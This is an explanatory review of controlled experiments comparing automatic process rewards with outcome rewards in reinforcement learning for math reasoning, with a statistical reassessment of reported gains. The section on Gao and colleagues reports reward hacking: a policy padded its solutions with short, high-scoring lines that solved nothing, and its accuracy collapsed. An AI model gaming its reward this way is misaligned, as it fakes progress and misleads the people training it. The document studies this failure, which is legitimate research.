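# Automatic process rewards versus outcome rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning: the controlled experiments

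## What is being compared, and what must a fair comparison hold fixed?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a language model is trained this way on mathematics problems, it repeatedly writes solutions, a procedure assigns each solution one or more numbers (the rewards), and an algorithm uses them to adjust the model's parameters. An outcome reward is a single number for the whole solution, while a process reward is given at the end of every step, usually a line or sentence.

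Under an outcome reward, a thirty-line solution that goes wrong in line four scores 0, and the score doesn't show where the error is. Process rewards score each step separately, which looks like a direct answer to the problem of credit assignment, or working out how much each step contributed to the result. For some time this was too expensive because people had to mark the steps by hand. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human markers with an automatic procedure. Since then, researchers have been able to train the same starting model once with each kind of reward and compare the two.

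### One problem, three ways to score it

In a small word problem, a school buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils, keeps 40 pencils for the office and shares the rest equally among 4 classes. Each class already had 5 pencils. How many does each class have now? The table shows two solutions, the second with a subtraction error. The model scores in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
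|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| Step 2 | 72 − 40 = 32 | 72 − 40 = 28 |
| Step 3 | 32 ÷ 4 = 8 | 28 ÷ 4 = 7 |
| Step 4 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| Answer check | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Process reward model | 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

The answer check is a rule that compares the final answer with the known correct one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a trained model that takes the whole solution and estimates how likely it is to be correct. To train one, researchers sample many solutions, label each with the answer check and fit the model to those labels. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score at the end of each step, so training it requires a label for each step.

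The answer check does not evaluate the reasoning. Suppose a third solution contains the same slip (72 − 40 = 28) and then a second one (28 ÷ 4 = 8). The errors cancel, so the answer is still 13 and the check returns 1. Wang, Li and colleagues call such solutions false positives and note that they also end up in an ORM's training data with the wrong label.

### From scores to updates

The language model being trained is called the policy. Given the problem and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). A rollout is a solution sampled from the policy, or a continuation sampled from a half-finished solution. The return at some point in a rollout is the total reward from there to the end. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for both kinds of reward. Under an outcome reward,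 the return is the same throughout the solution, 1 for all of A and 0 for all of B. Under process rewards, it is the sum of the step scores from that point on, so A has a return of 3.82 at its first step and 1.90 at its third.

The simplest algorithm raises the probability of each token in proportion to the return that followed it. This works on average but is very noisy, so practical algorithms first subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. The result, called the advantage, makes a token more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen. The two most common algorithms in these experiments differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline.

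PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gets it from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the return from any partial solution. After sampling rollouts and collecting rewards, PPO computes at each token how much the prediction was off:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(\text{after}) - V(\text{before})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at that token and $V$ is the critic's prediction. The advantage of a token is a sum of these errors from that token onward, usually with weights that shrink with distance. PPO then updates the policy, but a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved a set proportion away from its old value in the direction favoured by the advantage. Implementations usually also add a KL penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, typically the policy before training.

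PPO can locate errors with an outcome reward alone if the critic is accurate. Suppose the critic estimates a value of 0.6 before the second line of solution B and 0.2 after it. No reward arrives at that line, so the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which gives the mistake its own penalty. Real critics may not be that accurate. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a critic is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token when only the last token carries a reward.

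Their alternative, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With outcome rewards, every token of solution $i$ receives the same advantage. With process rewards, DeepSeekMath standardises all the step scores in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the standardised scores from the steps that end at or after it. Real groups are larger (64 solutions in DeepSeekMath), but the example below shows the advantages for a group of two, A and B.

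| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answer check | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A, step scores | +3.06 | +2.26 | +1.50 | +0.78 |
| B, answer check | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, step scores | −3.06 | −3.86 | −2.70 | −1.42 |

The step scores do put the largest penalty on the slip, but they also have side effects. The correct first line of B gets a heavy penalty because of what came after it, though the credit for the same line in A cancels this out, as it does under the answer check. The first and last lines of A are both sound, but the first gets about four times as much credit only because more steps follow it.

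### When the whole group agrees

With GRPO and an answer check, the policy learns nothing from a group whose solutions are all right or all wrong, regardless of what the solutions contain. The rewards are all identical, so every difference from the mean is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations either set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) does, or add a tiny constant to the denominator, which has the same effect. When $k$ of $G$ solutions are right, the size of the update scales with $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, according to a derivation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). For groups of eight, this factor is 0.5 at an even split, 0.33 when one solution is right and 0 when none is.

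Such groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the solutions are independent, a group is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, an expression that *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses to find the success rate below which most groups are useless. For $G = 8$ this rate is about 8%. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and found 28–45% of the material lost in this way. (They describe the figure as a share of training batches, though their formula counts the groups within a batch.)

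Step scores give unanimous groups a training signal because they vary even when the answers do not. A process-reward run can therefore beat plain GRPO largely because it has more groups to learn from, rather than because it judges steps well. Simpler methods can also make these groups usable. He and colleagues added made-up reward values to the unanimous groups, just enough to shift the mean and restore some spread, and reported gains of 4–6 percentage points over GRPO without scoring any steps. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other remedies, including DAPO, which detects unanimous groups and samples again. If the outcome run lacks any such remedy, the comparison does not show how much the step scores themselves contributed.

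### Step labels without annotators

Training a PRM without human labels requires a definition of a good step that a machine can apply. Wang, Li and colleagues define the quality of a step in *MATH-SHEPHERD* as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut a solution off after the step, have a language model, the completer, finish it $N$ times, and check the $N$ final answers. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction that are correct.

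For solution B with $N = 8$, seven of the eight continuations from step 1 reach 13, so the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 7/8 = 0.875. After the slip in step 2, seven continuations carry on from 28 and fail, but in one the completer rechecks the subtraction and gets 13. The hard label is still 1, while the soft label falls to 0.125. After step 3, none of the eight recovers, and both labels are 0. The hard labels therefore place the first error at step 3, one step too late.

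A hard label depends on the completer as well as the step. More sampling makes a bad step more likely to be labeled correct. If the completer recovers from a bad step one time in ten, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 34% at $N = 4$ and 57% at $N = 8$. Sound steps can also be mislabeled. In a difficult problem, the completer may succeed from a sound step only one time in twenty, and at $N = 8$ such a step gets a hard label of 0 about two times in three.

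Wang, Li and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps they had annotated by hand from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a completer of 70 billion parameters, the hard labels were 86% accurate at $N = 4$. Accuracy fell at larger $N$, and they suspected false positives were the cause. Soft labels came steadily closer to the human annotation as $N$ grew. But PRMs trained on the two kinds of label were about equally good at picking correct solutions, and the team used hard labels with $N = 8$ for their main experiments because these were more convenient to train on. Accuracy on 160 steps of easy problems is weak evidence of accuracy on long solutions to hard ones, where recovery from an error and failure after a sound step are probably both more frequent.

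Step scores can also come from a second language model that grades each step, or from the policy's own probabilities. For example, *EP-GRPO* describes a method that computes advantages from the policy's uncertainty at each token.

### What the two runs must share

Both runs must start from the same model, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on it. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated published models under uniform conditions. They found that reinforcement learning had clearly improved models that started from Qwen2.5-Math, a base model. Most of those that started from a small model already trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger system, showed no meaningful gain. The training problems must also be the same, because their difficulty relative to the policy determines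 how many groups are unanimous, and so how often the answer check gives no learning signal under GRPO. The runs must also share an algorithm. If the process run uses PPO and the outcome run uses GRPO, any difference in results may be partly due to PPO's critic, which GRPO lacks.

The number of rollouts is hard to equalise because automatic labelling uses rollouts before training starts. Math-Shepherd labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight continuations per step. One labelled step per solution would already require 3.5 million continuations, and each solution has several steps. By comparison, one pass over the 144,000 training questions of DeepSeekMath, at 64 solutions per question, takes 9.2 million rollouts. An experimenter can reasonably include the labelling rollouts or exclude them because a trained PRM can serve many runs. But a claim that process rewards are more sample-efficient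 (more accuracy per rollout) is hard to interpret without knowing whether the labelling rollouts were counted.

It is better to give each run its own hyperparameter search of equal size than to use identical settings, because the same setting can affect the two runs differently. In the pencil example, the step scores produced advantages of up to 3.86 in size, while the answer check produced advantages of 1, so the same KL penalty restrains the process run less than the outcome run.

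A comparison also depends on how each run's checkpoint, the saved state of the model whose results are reported, is chosen. Accuracy fluctuates during training, so picking the best of many checkpoints on the test set inflates the result, especially for a run with more checkpoints or larger fluctuations. *DyJR* (2026), which evaluated every 80 training steps on its test benchmarks without a separate validation set, acknowledges that selecting checkpoints this way can bias results upward. *Budget Internalization* (2026) uses a sounder procedure. For each of three random seeds, it reports both the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and the final one at a step fixed in advance.

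### Two differences in design

Comparisons that meet all these conditions can still ask different questions.

The outcome reward in the baseline may come from an ORM or from an answer check. The first experiments used a trained model. Math-Shepherd compared PPO with a PRM to PPO with an ORM, and the GRPO runs in DeepSeekMath also used trained models for both kinds of reward. If the process run wins such a comparison, that shows one trained scorer was more useful than another. The reason may be that step-level feedback helps. It may also be that the ORM made many mistakes, in which case an answer check, which makes hardly any, would have done as well without a trained reward model. The two baselines also behave differently under GRPO. An ORM seldom gives two solutions exactly the same score, so in a group of two wrong solutions scored 0.31 and 0.33, dividing by the tiny standard deviation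 still gives advantages of −1 and +1. The policy then receives a full-sized update from what may be noise, whereas the answer check would have produced no update. For mathematics problems with known answers, practitioners would use the answer check, so a process reward has to beat it to justify the extra computation.

The other difference is whether the process rewards replace the outcome reward or join it. In the DeepSeekMath formula above they replace it: the advantage contains step scores and nothing else, and a correct final answer pays only insofar as the PRM scores the last step highly. This invites reward hacking, in which the policy collects high step scores without solving the problem. The other design adds the two, for instance as

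$$R = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \sum_j r_{\text{step } j}$$

with a weight $\alpha$ that the experimenter chooses. A correct answer now always pays, and the step scores mostly sort solutions that share the same result. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the outcome run. At a very large $\alpha$ it is close to replacement, so a result at one weight may not hold at another. A failure under replacement and a small gain under addition are perfectly compatible, and it would be a mistake to count them as one vote against process rewards and one vote for them.

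### One run and thirty problems

Many papers on mathematical reasoning report scores on AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, and varied most on AIME 2024 and a 40-problem test. Moving the same model to different hardware shifted its AIME score by up to 8 points. Scores on larger tests vary much less. In their standardised results, one model scored 28.7 ± 4.8 on AIME 2024 and 84.9 ± 0.3 on a set of 500 problems. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on the small tests, and *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also warns that comparing models on a single run can easily mislead. For example, Open-RS, a family of models, had reported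 gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they repeated the evaluation.

Repeated evaluation cannot remove the randomness of training itself. Two runs with identical settings and different seeds see different rollouts and end up as different models. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a modified GRPO with the ordinary version at three training seeds, and the accuracies on AIME at one attempt per problem are 8.3 against 8.4, 8.6 against 7.6, and 8.2 against 8.7. Anyone who had run only the second seed, which happens to be the one in the paper's main experiment, would have seen a one-point win. The other two seeds give a small loss and a somewhat larger one. (The modified version does better in all three when the model gets 256 attempts at each problem, which is a sturdier finding.)

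How many runs would be enough? The standard power calculation, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies to this kind of training, gives the number needed for each method as

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference we want to detect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training seeds, and the $z$ terms set the tolerated error rates ($\alpha$ here is the significance level, not the weight above). At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, if the standard deviation is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. If the standard deviation is 2 points, 16 runs per method are enough to detect a 2-point gain. Hardly anyone trains that many models, so a lead of one or two points from a single pair of runs is weak evidence in either direction. The evidence becomes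 stronger mainly when the lead recurs across several starting models and on tests with hundreds of problems.

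## What gains did the first experiments report?

In the first two experiments with machine-made step labels, Math-Shepherd (December 2023) and DeepSeekMath (February 2024), step rewards beat outcome rewards. Peiyi Wang, Zhihong Shao and several others worked on both, and DeepSeekMath used Math-Shepherd's method to build its reward-model data, so its result is closer to a follow-up by the same group than to an independent replication.

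### Math-Shepherd's runs

Wang, Li and colleagues trained two policies of about 7 billion parameters, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. Both had already had three epochs of supervised training on MetaMATH, a collection of worked problems that expands the training sets of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The accuracies after this supervised training are the baseline for the results below.

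To build the reward models, the team sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of their 7B and 13B models. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer, LLemma-7B, a model pretrained on mathematical text, then generated eight continuations from each step. The team trained one copy of Mistral-7B on the resulting hard labels as the PRM and another on labels from the answer check as the ORM.

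Both reinforcement learning runs used PPO. One rewarded the model with the ORM's score at the last token, and the other with the PRM's score at the end of each step. The PRM run had no extra reward for a correct answer, so the step scores replaced the outcome reward.

The team also tried a simpler method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which samples eight solutions per question from the starting model, keeps those with correct answers and trains on them as ordinary examples. They tested every policy on the full test sets with greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks its most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

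| | Start | RFT | PPO with ORM | PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

The abstract gives the gain for Mistral-7B on GSM8K as 77.9 to 84.1, and later work often quotes it in that form. This is a gain of 6.2 points over a policy with no reinforcement learning, and PPO with the ORM already achieved 3.9 of those points. In the other three rows, the outcome run similarly achieved between 61% and 67% of the process run's improvement. The step rewards added 2.4 and 0.8 points over the outcome reward for LLaMA2-7B, and 2.3 and 1.7 points for Mistral-7B.

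### Could the gaps be chance?

Each accuracy is a proportion of a finite set of test problems, and a different set of similar problems would have given a slightly different figure. If we treat the two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ as coming from independent samples of $n$ problems, the standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and MATH has 5,000. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the standard error of the difference between accuracies of 81.8% and 84.1%, treated as independent, is √((0.818 × 0.182 + 0.841 × 0.159) / 1,319), or about 1.5 percentage points.

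| | Process minus outcome | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 2.4 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 2.3 | 1.46 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 1.7 | 0.93 | 1.8 |

None of the four gaps reaches two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for a difference that chance would seldom produce. But all four favour the step rewards, and the standard errors are probably too large because the calculation ignores that both policies answered the same problems. A paired test accounts for this by using only the problems that exactly one policy solves. If these are a share $d$ of the $n$ problems and the accuracy gap is $\Delta$, the standard error becomes $\sqrt{(d - \Delta^2)/n}$.

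If two policies had Mistral-7B's accuracies on GSM8K and were independent, exactly one of them would be correct on 28% of the problems. Policies that start from the same model and stay close to it probably disagree less often. At 10% disagreement, the standard error falls to 0.87 points, and the 2.3-point gap is 2.6 standard errors. The gap exceeds two standard errors if disagreement is below about 17%. The corresponding limits are 19% for LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K, 36% for Mistral-7B on MATH and only 8% for LLaMA2-7B on MATH. Running this test requires the list of problems each policy solved, not just the total accuracies.

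The evidence also looks stronger when we combine the two test sets, which contain different problems. Adding a policy's two ratios and dividing by √2 gives 2.4 for Mistral-7B and 1.7 for LLaMA2-7B. We can't pool all four ratios as if they came from separate trials, because both policies were tested on the same problems and trained with the same two reward models. If the ORM happened to be a poor one, it would have lowered the scores of both outcome-reward runs.

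Training adds randomness beyond the choice of test problems, and Wang, Li and colleagues report only one accuracy per policy and reward. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point across runs that differ only in their seed, the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is larger than the smallest gap in the table and more than half of the largest. These step rewards probably had a real advantage over this ORM, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

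### What the process reward had to beat

The outcome run learned from a trained model's guess about whether the answer was right, even though the right answers were available. RFT needs them in order to discard wrong solutions, and the team ran RFT on the same MetaMATH questions that they used for PPO. They could have run PPO with the answer check as its reward, but their table has no such run. RFT is the only method in it that used the check directly during policy training, and RFT never pushes the policy away from a wrong solution. It also draws all its solutions from the starting model instead of from the policy as it improves. Its small gains are a poor guide to what PPO with an answer check would have achieved. (Wang, Li and colleagues suggest another reason for them, which is that MetaMATH already includes data produced in a similar way.)

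An example in the December 2023 preprint of Math-Shepherd shows why the missing run matters. The problem, from a Hungarian school exam, is to find the 13th term of an arithmetic sequence, which is −18. An ORM built on the larger LLemma-34B scored a solution ending in −18 at 0.73 and one ending in −8 at 0.84, ranking the wrong solution higher. The PRM's score for the wrong solution dropped to 0.53 at the second step, where the sum goes wrong, and to 0.38 later. The preprint presents this as a success for step scores, which it is, but an answer check would also have ranked the two solutions correctly, without training, as long as the exam's answer was known.

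The same paper partly measures how much better the PRM was as a judge, using a test in which each reward model picks one of 256 solutions written by the starting Mistral-7B. Accuracy was 86.2% on GSM8K and 36.4% on a 500-problem subset of MATH with the ORM's choices, and 87.1% and 37.3% with the PRM's. The PRM's advantage was a modest 0.9 points on both. The gaps after PPO were larger on three of the four rows, which could mean that placing rewards at the end of each step helps beyond the quality of the scorer. A lucky pair of training runs could also produce gaps of that size.

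The PRM also had more information to learn from. With 10,000 training solutions for each reward model, choosing by the PRM was about 4 points more accurate than choosing by the ORM, so Wang, Li and colleagues call the PRM more data-efficient. This comparison counts the labelled solutions but not the continuations needed to label each step.

The gap may also come from the size of the rewards. The paper lists a single KL coefficient, 0.04, and a single learning rate per policy. A solution with six good steps can earn nearly 6 in the process run but at most 1 in the outcome run. Unless the implementation rescaled the advantages, some of the process run's lead may come from a KL penalty that was weaker relative to its rewards.

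After process training, the reward models were less useful for choosing among the policy's answers. On the 500 MATH problems, a majority vote over the improved policy's answers scored 42.3%, while picking the answer the PRM rated highest scored 41.1% and the ORM's top-rated answer scored 41.3%. Before the training, both reward models had beaten the majority vote. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the original reward model is no longer good enough for the stronger policy. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the difference is about six problems and both reward models still slightly beat the vote on GSM8K.

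### DeepSeekMath's comparison

Shao and colleagues moved the comparison from PPO to GRPO. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be all the step scores in the group, $r_{i,j}$ the score of step $j$ in solution $i$, and $\text{end}(j)$ the position of that step's last token. The rule behind the step-score advantages in the pencil example is then

$$\tilde{r}_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{R})}, \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\,\text{end}(j) \ge t} \tilde{r}_{i,j}$$

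Subtracting the group's mean lowers every step's score by the same amount. A step that scores above the mean then adds credit to everything written before it, while one that scores below the mean takes credit away, even if the step is correct.

The number of steps therefore affects the advantage. The average score in the pencil example is 0.655. If solution A split its last line into two, each scoring 0.96, the advantage of its first line would rise from 3.06 to 3.50, even though the mathematics would be the same. With an answer check, the extra line would not affect the advantage. Math-Shepherd's PPO rewards are more exposed to this problem because the scores are never negative and there is no penalty per step, so an extra step can only raise the total.

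Shao and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath-Instruct in four ways: RFT, an online version of RFT that samples fresh solutions from the current policy, GRPO with outcome rewards, and GRPO with process rewards. GRPO with process rewards did best on both benchmarks, followed by GRPO with outcome rewards and then online RFT. They take the advantage of process rewards over outcome rewards as evidence for the benefit of "fine-grained, step-aware gradient coefficients", meaning updates whose size varies from one step of a solution to the next.

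The paper reports this result only as accuracy curves for one small model, so standard errors can't be calculated as they were above. Its better-known figures are for a 7B policy, which reinforcement learning raised from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Like Math-Shepherd's rise from 77.9% to 84.1%, these are gains over the starting model. The paper has no outcome-trained model of that size for comparison, so these gains don't show whether step rewards work better than outcome rewards.

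Only the two RFT runs used the answer check as the reward. The two GRPO runs used reward models whose training data came from the check. GRPO's lead over online RFT does not by itself show that a learned reward is better than the check, because the two methods differ in more than the reward. Online RFT reinforces all correct solutions equally and ignores incorrect ones, whereas GRPO also makes poor solutions less likely. Shao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead to its positive and negative updates of varying size. GRPO with an answer check would also have negative updates, but it was not among the four methods tested. Later experiments filled this gap. For instance, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes a reward that adds learned scores to the answer check.

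### An earlier test with human labels

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) reported a less encouraging result from a similar comparison a month before Math-Shepherd. The team trained two reward models of 300 million parameters on PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators marked each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems. They then used PPO to train OPT-1.3B, a fairly weak general model.

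Their design differs from Math-Shepherd's in two further ways. The ORM's training labels recorded whether a solution contained an incorrect step, so even the outcome run learned from human judgements of the reasoning and not from final answers. The process runs combined the step scores into a single reward, given at the end of the solution rather than at each step. The experiment therefore compared ways of scoring a whole solution and did not test whether rewards along the way improve credit assignment.

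Pan and colleagues tried four ways of combining the scores. Applied to the invented scores for the pencil problem, they give:

| | Solution A (correct) | Solution B (one slip) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.955 | 0.355 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.003 |
| Maximum | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Minimum | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The maximum gave the best result on GSM8K, a relative gain of 33% over the starting model. The product also helped there, but the average and the minimum did not. All four lowered accuracy on MATH. The ORM gave a relative gain of 17% or 18% on MATH (the paper gives both figures) and no gain on GSM8K.

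These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies, which appear only in a bar chart. The text gives accuracies only for additional runs trained on one dataset at a time. These range from 0.5% to 2.6%, which Pan and colleagues describe as well below the main results. If the starting model solved, for example, 5% of each test, a relative gain of 33% on GSM8K would be 1.7 points, or 22 problems, which is slightly less than two standard errors. The MATH test was smaller, with about 500 problems left after the team removed those that overlapped with PRM800K, so a gain of 18% would be four or five problems.

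Pan and colleagues suggest that their PRM was too small to judge complex mathematics. A mismatch between the labels and the policy, OPT-1.3B, may also have contributed. Wang, Li and colleagues found that a PRM trained on PRM800K did worse than theirs at choosing among solutions by open models, which they attribute partly to PRM800K's solutions having come from GPT-4. OPT-1.3B's solutions would have differed even more from GPT-4's. Some of PRM800K's human labels are also wrong, about 20% according to Shao and colleagues.

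The oddest part of the result is that the maximum worked. It rewards a solution for its single best line and, in the pencil example, cannot distinguish the correct solution from the one with the slip. The minimum clearly distinguishes them, yet it made the policy worse on both tests. The gain on GSM8K therefore probably didn't come from the reward locating errors.

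## Do the gains survive when the final answer is checked by a rule?

None of the experiments so far used the answer check as the reward in PPO or GRPO, so they don't show whether step rewards can improve on it. In October 2024, Jiaxuan Gao, Shusheng Xu and colleagues tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. Their baseline policy learned from the answer check alone, and the others also received scores from an ORM or a PRM. Adding the ORM's scores made no difference. The PRM's scores ruined the policy in their original form but helped slightly after the team modified them.

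### Learned scores on top of the answer check

The main comparison started from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training questions came from MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the team kept the questions that had both right and wrong solutions. The same 7B model then acted as the completer, writing eight continuations from each step to determine the step's hard label, as in Math-Shepherd. The team trained the PRM from the same starting model as the policy.

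All runs used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and made five passes over the training questions. Each batch contained eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score, which was at most 1.

The table gives greedy accuracy on the 5,000 test problems of MATH. Figures are from the end of training unless marked.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Against answer check alone |
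|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | |
| Answer check | 30.58 | |
| Check + ORM | 30.57 | −0.01 |
| Check + PRM, raw scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | −19.42 |
| Check + PRM, normalised scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | −0.92 |
| Check + PRM, normalised scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | −18.22 |
| Check + PRM with Clip | 30.30 | −0.28 |
| Check + PRM with Delta | 30.68 | +0.10 |
| Check + PRM with both | 31.44 | +0.86 |

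After one epoch with raw scores, the policy solved fewer than half as many problems as before training. It had learned to write many short, high-scoring lines that did nothing to solve the problem. The answer check was part of the reward throughout, but these weights let extra lines outweigh it. A wrong answer forfeits 5 points, while six extra lines scoring 0.9 each add 5.4. *Stop Summation* (2025) likewise reports that training on the sum of a process reward model's step scores collapsed almost immediately.

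The team uses two remedies, Clip and Delta, to prevent extra steps from continually raising the total reward. Clip gives no reward for good steps and only penalizes poor ones. Delta gives rewards based on the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps.

The normalised run used standardised step scores, as DeepSeekMath did. At epoch 2 its accuracy was about one point below that of the answer-check run, and from epoch 3 it fell sharply, so a two-epoch experiment would have missed the collapse. Math-Shepherd's summed scores and DeepSeekMath's standardised scores resemble the two versions that failed here, but neither paper reports a collapse. Differences in the starting models, the amount of training or, for DeepSeekMath, the algorithm may explain why.

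### Why the ORM has nothing to add

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on labels from the answer check, so at best it predicts what the check would return. That prediction is useful for choosing among a model's several attempts at a new question when nobody knows the right answer. During training the check itself is available, so the prediction adds no information about the result.

The ORM can still score solutions differently when the check treats them alike. In the pencil example, solution A would earn 5 + 0.92 = 5.92 and solution B would earn 0.35. A solution that reached 13 through two cancelling errors would earn between 5 and 6, and a good ORM might place it below A. But the ORM's training data label such solutions as correct, which makes a lower score less likely. The ORM's weight was also too small to make a wrong solution worth more than a right one. Gao and colleagues found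 that the runs with and without the ORM were similar in accuracy, solution length and number of steps.

Math-Shepherd's outcome run used an outcome reward model (ORM) instead of a rule-based check of the final answer. It is unknown how much this hurt its results, because Gao and colleagues trained only on the ORM combined with the check, never on the ORM alone.

### Six starting models

The paper's main results table compares the best variant, which uses both Clip and Delta, with the starting models. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct improves from 50.19% to 68.76%. An appendix gives the accuracies with the answer check alone, which are needed to see what the step rewards contributed. The next table shows them for MATH. Its last column repeats the comparison with answers sampled from the policy's own probabilities (temperature 1) instead of greedy decoding.

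| Starting model (all "Instruct") | Start | Answer check | Check + step rewards | Gain from step rewards | Same gain, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.90 | 30.58 | 31.44 | +0.86 | +1.15 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 69.98 | 70.26 | 70.94 | +0.68 | +1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.00 | 76.34 | 76.78 | +0.44 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.54 | 60.14 | 60.54 | +0.40 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.30 | 76.42 | 76.00 | −0.42 | +0.97 |
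| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.30 | 83.16 | 83.38 | +0.22 | +1.27 |

For Qwen2-1.5B, the answer check accounts for 5.68 of the 6.54 points gained, or 87%. (The appendix prints 4.68 instead of 5.68, but the accuracies it reports give 5.68.) Across the six models, the step rewards add an average of 0.36 points with greedy decoding, and one model gets worse.

The results with sampled answers are more favourable to step rewards. All six comparisons show a gain, and the average gain is 1.24 points. If step rewards had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all six would be positive one time in 64. They aren't fully independent, because they share the test problems and the solutions used to train the PRMs, but I would be surprised if the whole pattern were luck.

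On GSM8K the gains with sampled answers are smaller, from 0 to 0.83 points.

The appendix also reports how often at least one of 16 attempts at a MATH problem succeeds. The step rewards changed this rate by between −0.18 and +0.44 points. The step rewards seem to have made the policies more consistent on problems they could already sometimes solve, without helping them solve many new ones.

### How solid is the 0.86-point gain?

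The 0.86-point gain amounts to 43 of the 5,000 problems. If we treat the two policies' results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.92 points, so the gain is slightly less than one standard error. In a paired test, the gain reaches two standard errors only if the policies disagree on fewer than about 9% of the problems. At 15% disagreement, it is 1.6 standard errors.

The figure is probably also too high because the team used this model to choose the method. They tried Clip, Delta and the combination on it, measured all three on the MATH test set, and then used the best one on the other five models. Those five played no part in the choice, and their average gain with greedy decoding is 0.26 points.

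Changing ordinary training settings affected the baseline's accuracy more than adding step rewards did. With the answer check alone, Qwen2-1.5B reached 29.12% when each batch held one solution to each of 1,024 questions and 30.58% when it held eight solutions to each. Across three settings with 8,192 solutions per batch, accuracy ranged from 30.12% to 30.66%. For Qwen2-7B, quadrupling the number of questions per batch added 1.08 points, while the step rewards added 0.40. Gao and colleagues report one accuracy per setting, with no repeats under different seeds, so some of these differences may be noise.

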